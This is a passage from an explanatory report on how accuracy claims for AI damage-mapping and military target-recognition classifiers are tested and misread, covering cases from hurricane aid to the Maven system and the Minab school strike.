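| Damaged dialysis centres found, out of 4 (ground records) | 0 | 1 |
| Undamaged hospitals and dialysis centres wrongly flagged, out of 31 | 2 | 1 |
| Pharmacies flagged, out of 454 (no record to check against) | 46 | 17 |

Each map flagged three of the seven damaged facilities, a recall of 43%. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be between 10% and 82%, so the study doesn't show which model is better. Both models rarely flagged undamaged facilities, so a responder could have acted on a flag with some confidence, but an unflagged clinic might still have been damaged.

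The recall figure combines two kinds of evidence. The maps found five of a possible six when checked against another reading of satellite images, but only one of a possible eight when checked against a record from the ground. The numbers are tiny, and part of the gap may be explained by hospitals being larger and further from their neighbours, which makes them easier to assess. Still, this is the pattern to expect if people and software viewing the same roofs from above miss the same damage.

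The researchers also measured how far the maps agreed with each other. They used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Microsoft map flagged 51 of the 492 facilities and the Google map flagged 21. The kappa between the two maps was 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That implies that only about 13 facilities were flagged on both maps, and that the maps agreed on about 91% of facilities overall. Most of that agreement was on unflagged facilities, and two maps flagging the same numbers at random would have agreed on 86%. An agency that sent teams to the flagged facilities would have visited mostly different places depending on which map it used. In İskenderun, the kappa was 0.05, close to chance.

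To find the causes of the errors, two of the researchers examined satellite images of 50 facilities. In four cases, the facility's recorded position was wrong. In 13, the Microsoft map had merged several small buildings into one outline. If three buildings of equal size share an outline and one collapses, only a third of the outline is damaged, which is below the 40% threshold, so all three are marked as undamaged. The Google map had the wrong points for nine facilities, usually because it put several on one large building, so damage to a single wing could cause a whole hospital to be marked as damaged.

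In 11 cases, one or both models misjudged the damage itself, and in six of those the building had completely collapsed. Robinson and colleagues, whose laboratory made the Microsoft map, attribute such misses partly to rubble that fell outside a building's outline, which the map did not count toward that building. A collapsed building may also no longer look like the buildings the model was trained to recognize.

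The team then looked for badly hit neighbourhoods instead of assessing each facility separately. They divided the cities into cells of an eighth of a square kilometre and counted a facility as probably damaged if its cell was among the worst quarter. The Microsoft map now identified five of the seven damaged facilities, with four false alarms, and the Google map identified four, with five false alarms. Because a flag now means only that a clinic is in a badly hit area, it is enough to decide where to set up a field hospital but not whether a particular clinic can take patients.

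### When drone and satellite labels disagree

Few damage maps get even this much outside checking. Most published scores only measure agreement with labels that people made from images. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, using 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, nine in ten of them after Ian. Volunteers labelled the satellite images on the Joint Damage Scale, and reviewers corrected the labels without seeing the drone images. The researchers then compared the results with existing drone labels on the same scale.

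The satellite and drone labels disagreed for 29% of the buildings. This is the most favourable figure, because most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image and the researchers counted a match if any of them agreed with the drone label. When they used only the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone flight, the disagreement rose to 32%. Two satellite images of the same building received different labels only 7% of the time, so most of the disagreement comes from the switch between satellite and drone images.

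Where the satellite and drone labels differed, the satellite labels mostly showed less damage. They put at least a fifth more buildings in the "no damage" class. Of the buildings labelled "minor damage" from drone images, more were labelled "no damage" than "minor damage" from satellite images. The counts of destroyed buildings hardly differed. A satellite map may therefore give a fair count of destroyed houses but a poor count of those with lesser damage, such as holes in the roof.

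Manzini and colleagues do not claim that the drone labels are correct. Drone images are far more detailed, at about 3 centimetres per pixel against 30 or more for satellites, but they are also taken from above, and the team had no ground inspections to check either set of labels against. Even so, the disagreement between the labels limits what an accuracy score can mean. Suppose a classifier matches satellite labels for 90% of buildings, and satellite labels match drone labels for 71%. The classifier might match the drone labels for as few as 61% of buildings, if all its mistakes fall on buildings where the two sets of labels agree, or as many as 81%, if every mistake happens to match the drone label. The 90% score does not show where in that range the classifier falls. For the same reason, a three-point gain on satellite labels does not show that a supplier's new version would send help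 to more of the right houses.

Satellite labels are also harder to get right. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, followed 74,128 building labels through two rounds of checking. Of the 187 people who made the labels, 179 were school pupils who took part through outreach events. A committee of researchers eventually changed 37% of the original satellite labels. Even after a single reviewer had checked the labels, the committee changed 21% of those from satellites, 14% of those from crewed aircraft and 7% of those from drones. The team behind the widely used xBD collection checked all its labels for obvious errors and gave a random 4% an expert review. Different people labelled xBD, so the 21% figure can't be assumed to apply to it. An official can reasonably ask a supplier who labelled the test images, how many a second person checked and how many labels changed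 as a result.

Few damage maps have been compared with field inspections. The largest comparison Manzini and colleagues found for their 2025 audit was the 830-building check of the Rolling Fork tornado map. Agencies often cannot share inspection records for privacy reasons, and ground inspectors and image labelers use different damage scales. Manzini and Gottron write in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the group is now comparing its drone data with the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA's) ground assessments from Hurricane Ian.

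### Florida: a drone system in use

The same group at Texas A&M University used a classifier during Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. The group believes this was the first use of machine learning on drone images in a real disaster response. A drone team from Florida's emergency response force flew where the responsible state and local agencies directed it, for the agencies' own operational purposes. Software stitched the photographs into a single map-like image, and the researchers, working remotely, ran the classifier on the known building outlines. They inspected all the results before passing any to emergency managers. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the classifier assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

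Before the storms, they had tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that it had not met in training. It scored a macro F1 of 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Macro" means the researchers calculated F1 separately for each of the five damage classes and took the plain average, so a rare class such as "destroyed" counted as much as a common one. A score of 0.554 is well below a perfect 1, and it measures only agreement with labels that people made from drone images.

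The deployment added no evidence on the system's accuracy, because Manzini, Perali and colleagues did not compare its 415 assessments with inspections. Their paper, *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025), describes what delayed or spoiled the output and states that it is "not a study of the accuracy or correctness" of the system. The 18 minutes of computing began only after a wait of about a day for the images, because the crews had too little wireless capacity to send them.

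The researchers measured how much the model's output changed when its input changed. At Dekle Beach, the drone crew had shrunk the image so that it would transmit quickly, and the researchers judged the results invalid and withheld them. After the crews had gone home and the full-size image arrived, the researchers ran the model again, and 82.6% of the buildings received a different label. They also compared results from correctly placed building outlines with results from slightly misplaced ones, and 39.1% of the labels differed. These percentages measure changed labels, not errors, though the companion paper treats the 39.1% as lost performance. The changes show that whoever runs such a system must check the resolution and alignment of every image, because the model returns a label even when these are wrong. The total of 415 buildings appears to include Dekle Beach. If so, fewer than 415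 assessments reached emergency managers.

The people who caught the bad output had built the model and knew what its failures looked like. The group considers relying on them unsustainable and has trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies to use the system. Only one of the trainees' questions was about how well the model performed. They mostly wanted results in formats their agencies already used. That is sensible in an emergency, but it suggests that future reviewers will be less likely to notice a bad map.

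A larger trial followed in May 2026, during an exercise with agencies in Florida and Missouri. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) ran the system, by now named CLARKE, on images from nine drone missions and reported the results in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26 Exercise*. No disaster had happened, and the researchers found damage on only 31 of the 320 buildings. CLARKE's building component scored a micro F1 of 0.834, which they call acceptable. When every building gets exactly one label, micro F1 is the share of buildings labelled correctly. If the other 289 buildings were all undamaged, a program that labelled every building "no damage" would have scored 0.90. The trial shows that the software ran smoothly in two states, but the score is weak evidence that CLARKE can tell damaged houses from sound ones.

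The exercise was much more informative about roads. CLARKE marked 35% of the road length as damaged, when about 5% was, and on one mission it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. Shadows, dark tar surfaces, overhanging trees and road lines that did not match the image all caused errors. The researchers concluded that the road component was not ready for use. According to Manzini and Gottron, however, the group had supplied emergency managers with both road and building assessments during the 2024 storms. The exercise exposed the fault on a quiet day with mostly intact roads, and an agency could run the same test before any hurricane season.

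### Jamaica, Madagascar and Venezuela

When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the United Nations used a classifier on a far larger scale. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation office, had developed it with Google Research and the UN Satellite Centre. The classifier covered 3,776 square kilometres and gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings. The office reports similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94 against damage assessments that analysts made by hand, and treats scores above 0.8 as good enough for operational use.

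The score is an r², the square of the correlation between two maps. In the published example, from the parish of St Elizabeth, the maps show the density of damage in each area, and the comparison accounts for the model mainly detecting severe damage and destruction. Two maps can match closely on density but mark different houses. If each marks half the buildings in one village and a tenth in the next, the correlation is the same whether or not they mark the same buildings. Correlation also ignores scale, so a map that showed half the damage in every area would score 1. The analysts also worked from imagery, so both maps could miss a flooded house with an undamaged roof.

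None of this matters much for the main use the UN Development Programme describes, which was to estimate the debris left by the storm, 4.8 million tonnes, and work out where to clear it first. That planning needs area totals, and severe damage produces most of the rubble. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Satellite remote sensing in disaster relief* (2025) lists other needs of emergency staff and survivors, such as finding passable roads and assessing damage to homes. A score for density in an area would not justify using the same map to decide which households receive a repair grant.

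Microsoft's laboratory mapped parts of Jamaica after the same storm and published recall and precision for single buildings. Its figures from several disasters show how much the results of similar methods vary from place to place:

| Place and event | Recall | Precision | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahaina, Hawaii, wildfire, 2023 | 99% | 96% | experts reading images |
| Black River, Jamaica, Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | 96% | 82% | experts reading images |
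| Montego Bay, Jamaica, Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | 86% | 71% | experts reading images |
| St Elizabeth, Jamaica, Hurricane Melissa, 2025 (aircraft images) | 76% | 91% | experts reading images |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, Cyclone Gezani, February 2026 | 97% | 79% | experts reading images |
| Toamasina, a second pass, March 2026 | 83% | 87% | experts reading images |
| Rolling Fork, Mississippi, tornado, 2023 | 80% | 86% | ground data |

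Damage in Lahaina was easy to detect because a fire that guts a house usually destroys the roof, which is visible from above. For the storms, the map missed between 3% and 24% of damaged buildings, depending on the storm, so an agency cannot assume that the rate from the last disaster applies to the next. Precision also depends on how common damage is, as the example of the two towns showed.

The laboratory classed many buildings in Toamasina as damaged after the February pass but as undamaged after the March one. Owners may have repaired them or cleared the debris, the second image may have shown them differently, or the model may have classified them inconsistently. Robinson and colleagues say they cannot yet distinguish between these explanations. If an agency had paid households based on the February map, an auditor using the March one would find thousands of apparent inclusion errors,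 including some families who had used the money to repair their homes.

After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, the laboratory had five satellite scenes that partly overlapped. Where two scenes produced different results for a building, it kept the disagreement in the published data as a sign of uncertainty. This takes almost no extra work and gives inspectors a list of buildings to visit first.

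### Los Angeles: a complaint from a competitor

*AI-powered catastrophe assessment tools would get a human analyst fired* (Urosevic, 2026), an article for insurers, quotes David Heathcote, a former British military image analyst, on errors he says AI tools made in assessing the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. He says that some tools mistook parked cars for buildings and assessed them for damage, and that one reported a baseball diamond as destroyed. Heathcote is head of intelligence at McKenzie Intelligence Services, which sells insurers assessments by human analysts, so he gains if insurers distrust automated ones. The article doesn't name the tools or count the errors. Its 20% error rate is a figure Heathcote uses for argument, not a measurement.

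The errors are still plausible, because a tool that has to find buildings as well as judge them can mistake any regular shape for a house. A tool that scores only known outlines, as HASTE does, should be much less prone to this, though it fails in other ways when the outlines are wrong. Heathcote also describes a tool that classed almost everything in a South American city as damaged, in an image from before the disaster. Any buyer can repeat that test by running a damage classifier on an image from before the event. The classifier should flag almost nothing, and anything it does flag is a false positive that needs no inspector to confirm it.

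Better evidence is available for Los Angeles, because inspectors from CAL FIRE, California's fire agency, recorded damage building by building. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) uses their records of the Eaton and Palisades fires to test a model on disasters that were not in its training data. Insurers could ask every supplier to run the same test.

### When the map helps to decide who is paid

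GiveDirectly's payments after American hurricanes are a clear example of a damage map directing money. After Hurricanes Fiona and Ian in 2022, GiveDirectly paid more than $3.3 million to 4,748 households. In Florida it selected 386 census block groups, the small areas for which the census publishes statistics, by weighing predicted damage, poverty and population. It did not use the images to choose between households within those areas.

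Stokel-Walker's *Hurricane Ian Destroyed Their Homes. Algorithms Sent Them Money* traces the accuracy claim for SKAI, the Google classifier, to a 2020 workshop paper in which its assessments matched those of human experts 85% to 98% of the time. That figure again measures agreement with people, and it predates Ian. Averaging over an area cancels some of the mistakes on single houses, but only if those mistakes are random. If the sea flooded a neighbourhood but the wind left its roofs intact, the whole area could score too low. The charity was aware of flooding as a separate problem by 2024, when its head of US programmes told CBS News that the images showed both flooding and roof damage.

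GiveDirectly's payments after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in autumn 2024 reached 1,636 families, according to its *Cash Relief for Hurricane Survivors* (2024). The food-benefits app used for enrolment probably excluded more families than the damage classifier did. *AI is being used to send some households impacted by Helene and Milton cash payments* (Aoun Angueira, 2024) reports that the app served 5 million of the 22 million households receiving food benefits. If the chosen areas were typical, more than three-quarters of such households there could not have been paid even with a perfect damage map. People in parts of North Carolina also had no electricity to charge their phones. Chris Smith, who ran FEMA's aid to individuals until 2022, told Aoun Angueira that a public programme has less freedom to experiment than a charity because people will want to know how the government chose whom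 to help.

FEMA has used images in household aid for two decades. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, inspectors could not reach many homes, and Claims Journal (2005) reported that the agency planned to help eligible evacuees on the basis of satellite maps of water depth. The agency had also visually inspected more than 200 places within the mapped areas. Today FEMA produces Geospatial Damage Assessments from imagery, and GovCIO Media & Research's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response* reports that it uses them to speed up emergency assistance to survivors. According to FEMA's *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs* (2025), the aim is to understand the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours. In June 2026, NAPSG Foundation's *Blue Sky Hurricane Prep QA* (2026) still directed emergency managers to contacts at FEMA for access to the data and training.

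FEMA considers satellite and aerial images alongside flood data, search teams' reports and in-person inspections, according to a news release reproduced in Visit DeSoto's *FEMA home inspections may be needed for applicants*. A household that applies may therefore get a visit, an option that people outside GiveDirectly's chosen areas did not have.

Dewberry, a firm that supplies FEMA with damage labels, assesses too many buildings to recheck easily by hand. According to Esri, which sells mapping software, a Dewberry analyst used to assess about 100 buildings an hour by eye, and the firm's automated system now assesses 410,000. At the old rate, an analyst would need 4,100 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to recheck one hour's output. Esri writes that Dewberry compares the model's results with labelled examples to get a "quick qualitative" idea of how well it did. An official deciding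 on household payments would need precision and recall measured on a random sample of homes that somebody had visited.

FEMA adopted another shortcut, which did not involve imagery, without checking such a sample. In 2020 its inspectors stopped listing each item of damage and began to estimate the overall level from a few signs, such as the height of the floodwater. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that average awards were 35% lower under the new method and that FEMA had not assessed the accuracy of its estimates. Lower awards do not prove that the new method was wrong, since the storms differed and the old awards may have been too high. FEMA could have tested the method by inspecting some of the same homes both ways.

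After Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana in August 2020, SBP, a charity that rebuilds homes after disasters, feared that FEMA's remote assessments had reduced aid awards. SBP's *What FEMA's COVID-19 Changes Could Mean for Winter Storm Recovery* explains that the charity compared the awards with those from similar disasters and checked FEMA's data against aerial images.

In Lake Charles, the city that Hurricane Laura hit hardest, agencies relied on drone images instead of visits. The audit by Manzini and colleagues cites a 2024 National Academies study, which found that people labelling the images misjudged the damage, so contractors demolished houses that the owners could have repaired. The agencies afterwards refused to use virtual inspections in future disasters. No classifier was involved, and visiting each house before demolishing it could have caught the mistake.

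## Testing target recognition before it informs strikes

An army usually can't send someone to check whether a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher, the way an agency that doubts a damage map can send someone to look at the house. It may also have few pictures of the enemy's launchers on which to test its software. Armed forces publish little about their tests. Even for the best-documented system, the US military's Maven Smart System, few accuracy figures for the image classifiers are public, and news sites have repeated them in ways that change their meaning.

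### From a yellow box to a proposed strike

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The name now covers two things that need separate tests, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image classifiers, which the military calls automatic target recognition, search images for objects. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that displays their detections alongside other intelligence. Testers can score the classifiers against labelled images, but no single percentage can describe the platform's performance, because its results also depend on other data and on the people who use it.

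The classifiers search satellite and drone images for military equipment such as tanks and aircraft, and the platform draws a yellow box around each possible target. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, the platform outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. It puts these on one map with radar, intercepted signals and other feeds, which may confirm or contradict a detection. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

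An analyst reviews the label the software gave the object. A user can then select the object as a target, and the platform ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers and contractors who developed the platform with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. She describes software that passes each request up the chain of command for approval.

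A detection therefore becomes a proposed target only when a person selects it, but the platform has removed most of the work this used to take. Probasco reports that about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Her comparison concerns efficiency and does not show how many of the chosen targets were correct.

The platform also contains a large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. A former chief technology officer of Maven said that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. A mistaken detection can then become evidence for a pattern that the model reports to an analyst. In 2026 the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on uses such as fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has challenged the decision in court. Whoever replaces the language model has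 to test the platform again with the new one, because the earlier results describe a different system.

### Moving objects, listed sites and people

Recognising objects in images matters most when the target moves or was previously unknown. Fixed targets usually come to a commander by another route, which Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes. Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of buildings such as schools. Specialists match each target with a weapon, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the database into orders for up to two days ahead.

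A missile aimed at a naval base in that database needs only the coordinates, so a classifier that confuses tanks with lorries does no harm there. Former officials said the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, happened because a building on the list had become a school. A classifier that recognised every tank would not have revealed that change.

A mobile missile launcher may be gone within the hour. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, the journalist who wrote *Project Maven*, describes a case in Ukraine in which US forces passed on the position of what they took to be a launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. That leaves little time to gather other evidence, so much more depends on whether the software and the analyst identified the object correctly.

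The US campaign against Iran struck both kinds of target, but outsiders can't reconstruct the proportions. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. "Identify" could mean that software found an unknown object in an image, which would test the image classifiers, or that it picked a known site from a long list, which would not.

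The Gospel system, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, reviews surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that may belong to the enemy. It recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Public descriptions do not establish how much its recommendations rely on images, so outsiders cannot estimate how many of its errors come from misreading them. Lavender, another Israeli system used in Gaza, scored people from surveillance data for suspected links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and listed tens of thousands of Palestinian men. Because it does not classify images, testing it would mean checking who those men were.

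In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence on the identity and location of militants informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. Their statement covers AI-generated intelligence in general, so it is not evidence about image recognition in particular.

### What the 60% figure could mean

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times), reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. She attributes the figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 60% and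 84%, and adds that they come from tests and that the analysts were working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It also notes that the training images came disproportionately from deserts and that the success rate drops elsewhere.

The figures therefore seem to come from the military's own tests of its own system. Neither account gives the number of images, the types of object, the sensors, or the time the analysts had. Neither defines "correctly", and the definition could change the meaning completely. Suppose the test images contain 100 tanks:

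- If the software flags 60 of the tanks and nothing else, its recall is 60% and its precision is 100%. It misses 40 tanks but never points at the wrong thing.
- If it flags all 100 tanks and 67 other objects, its recall is 100% and its precision is 60%. Two in five of its flags are wrong.
- If testers show it 100 vehicles that somebody has already found, and it names the type correctly for 60, the result does not measure false alarms over empty ground at all.

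The comparison with analysts is just as hard to apply. Suppose both figures are recall, so that out of 100 tanks the software finds 60 and the analysts find 84. If the analysts review only what the software flags, they can find at most 60, or about 50 if their mistakes are unrelated to the software's (0.60 × 0.84). If they also search the images themselves, they and the software together would find between 84 and 100, or about 94 if their mistakes are unrelated. An official who is told "60% against 84%" needs to know which procedure the unit will follow.

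Test scores also depend on the choice of labels, since a classifier with two broad labels will usually score better than one with twenty. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, an early supplier, found the finer categories too hard for its algorithms and reduced them to "people" and "vehicles". The project had hoped to tell men, women and children apart, and a correct label of "person" does not help an analyst do that. Manson stresses that such early cases do not represent today's algorithms, which improved markedly during the war in Ukraine.

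Two other published figures describe false alarms more directly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in its early use in Somalia were incorrect, a precision below 50%. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. Over 500 square kilometres, that would be 5,000 incorrect detections. If the area held 50 real targets and the software found them all, about 1% of its detections would be correct. People would have to discard the rest unless other data filtered them out.

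The same review describes a case in the software's favour. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. It took the analyst 40 seconds to notice him. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. One case picked out afterwards does not establish how often the software outperforms analysts, but it shows why a fair test has to measure the analysts as well.

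### Why 60% is not the error rate in Iran

Some pages published during the Iran war present the 2024 figure as a finding about that war. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* puts Maven's "overall targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign" at about 60% and concludes that roughly two in five targets contained significant errors. The article credits Defense News, which circulated Livingstone's article. Livingstone wrote that Maven could identify *objects* at the 60% rate, and dated the data to 2024. The Slop, which calls itself an AI newsroom, gives the 60% in the present tense in an article on the Iran strikes, without dating the test.

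The 2024 tests cannot support the claim's literal implication that about 400 of the first 1,000 targets were mistaken. They measured whether software recognised objects in images, whereas choosing a target also involves analysts, other intelligence and a commander. Many objects that a classifier misidentifies never become targets, and many targets, especially fixed military sites, never depended on a classifier. If the 60% was recall, the other 40% were objects that the software missed, which would not lead anyone to strike them.

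The tests are also at least two years older than the campaign. Suppliers have changed the software since then, and the conditions over Iran were different. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting detects fewer than half the targets on his front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works for large offensives against targets in the open, and many Iranian bases may be such targets.

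None of this shows that the real error rate in Iran was low. A list of fixed sites can be badly wrong for reasons unrelated to image recognition, and a rushed review may stop few mistakes. To find the rate, investigators would have to take a random sample of the targets struck and establish what each one was. Neither page cites such a count.

### A missile seen from another angle

A good test result can mislead if the test conditions were ideal. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports 2021 remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force officer for intelligence and surveillance, about an experimental target recognition program. The program performed well in perfect conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, used to look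 for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time.

Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time while it was 90% confident that it was right. People often retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%, but he gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions. "It was confidently wrong," he said, and he blamed the training data. Livingstone places the 25% in "real conditions", whereas Defense One describes a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the errors.

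A missile photographed from the side shows its length, its nose and the vehicle beneath it. From overhead, the same missile may be a thin bright line on a dark rectangle. A model trained only on side views has learned pixel patterns that may be absent from overhead images, but it still has to give an answer. Maven has had this problem, called distribution shift, on a larger scale. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine also caused problems, as did Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, says foliage and decoys cause problems too.

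The usual remedy is to collect more images of the new conditions, but armed forces often can't. Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get from every angle than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones. These may help in training, but a test on synthetic images mainly shows how well the model handles images from the same generator. Testing on the few real images available leaves wide uncertainty. If a test set contains only 20 launchers and the software finds 18, the measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

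How developers split their images between training and testing matters as much as how many they have. As with poverty maps, a test on images drawn from the same pool as the training data is a poor guide to how a system will perform in a new country. Developers should therefore hold back an entire theatre, season or type of sensor from training and report the result for each. A buyer who plans to use a system in jungle should ask how it scored on jungle images when it had trained on none.

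### When a confidence score can be trusted

Most classifiers attach a score to each detection, and users tend to read 0.9 as "90% likely to be right". That reading is justified only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten detections scored at 0.9 are correct, and likewise for other scores. To check this, testers group detections by score and count how many in each group are right. The table shows invented numbers for 1,000 detections, chosen to match the two averages Simpson gave.

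| Confidence score | Detections | Correct in familiar conditions | Correct in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 168 (28%) |
| 0.85 | 300 | 255 (85%) | 66 (22%) |
| 0.75 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 16 (16%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 250 (25%) |

In familiar conditions the scores match the results in every row. In the new conditions the average score is still 0.90, but only a quarter of the detections are correct. A common summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

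calibration error = sum over the groups of (share of detections in the group × gap between score and hit rate)

This gives 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.65 for the new conditions and zero for familiar ones.

Acting only on the highest scores would not solve the problem here. A threshold of 0.95 would discard 400 detections, and 72% of those left would still be wrong. With labelled images from the new conditions, developers could recalibrate the system so that it reported 0.28 instead of 0.95. That would warn the user, but it would not help the software find more missiles. Good calibration doesn't prove that a system is useful either. A program that gave every object a score of 0.5, and was right about half of them, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores couldn't help anyone choose between the objects.

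Calibration can also fail when the objects look exactly as they did in the test, because the base rate has changed. Suppose half the candidate objects in a test were launchers, and the scores were well calibrated there. In the area of operations, only one candidate in 100 is a launcher. The correction works on odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a launcher in the new area / odds of a launcher in the test)

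In the test, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 that an object was a launcher. The overall odds of a launcher were 1 to 1 in the test but are 1 to 99 in the new area, so the new odds are 9 × 1/99, or about 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%. If a test set contains a far larger share of launchers than the real landscape, every score will be too high unless someone corrects for the difference.

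### Who runs the tests

Most publicly known testing involves the people who build and use the software. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which companies changed Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps tried it in an exercise, and the developers acted on the soldiers' comments. The exercises began as simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. This cycle catches some problems quickly. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

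But the general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and a practice range is a poor place to measure false positives. The organisers choose the targets, and the range may not contain the farm machinery, school buses and families that an army would meet elsewhere. Soldiers are also more likely to notice when the software misses a tank in front of them than when wrong detections slowly increase across a whole region.

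A second layer of checks comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies the US military with intelligence from maps and images. In September 2024 it launched a pilot to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (NGA, 2024). DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the agency wanted to set a government standard for judging how robust and reliable image models are. Accreditation evaluates how a program develops and tests its model. That could reveal a test set drawn from the same flights as the training set, but it is different from measuring how often the model is right over a particular country in winter. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process in which companies can submit models for validation.

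The agency's independence is limited because it has also produced models. It took over the image side of Maven in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, and CSIS writes that the agency's work included making the image classifiers. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered oversight of the Maven Smart System moved to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. That office is also responsible for spreading the platform through the armed forces, so it too has an interest in favourable test results.

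The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads a separate office that oversees the testing of major weapons in realistic conditions. The office does not build or buy the systems, so it is the most natural source of an independent figure. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and to assess the risk of harm to civilians. They also ask whether the Pentagon can get enough data from suppliers to monitor performance itself, since the systems are often proprietary.

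Outsiders have even less information. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests. Much of what the public knows about its errors comes from people who chose to talk to journalists.

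## Checking that images and records are current: the Minab school strike

Most of what the public knows about the worst targeting error of the Iran war also comes from officials who talked to journalists. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military acted on a US target database that still listed the building as part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. That description had been wrong for most of a decade. An accuracy test would not have exposed the mistake, because such tests measure whether software or an analyst can tell what an image shows, not whether a target record is up to date.

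### How a naval building became a school

The school occupied a building that once belonged to the compound. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported early in the war that maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, commercial satellite images also show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Erfan's article is a second-hand account of an investigation that Bloomberg published in September 2026, and it appeared in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration.

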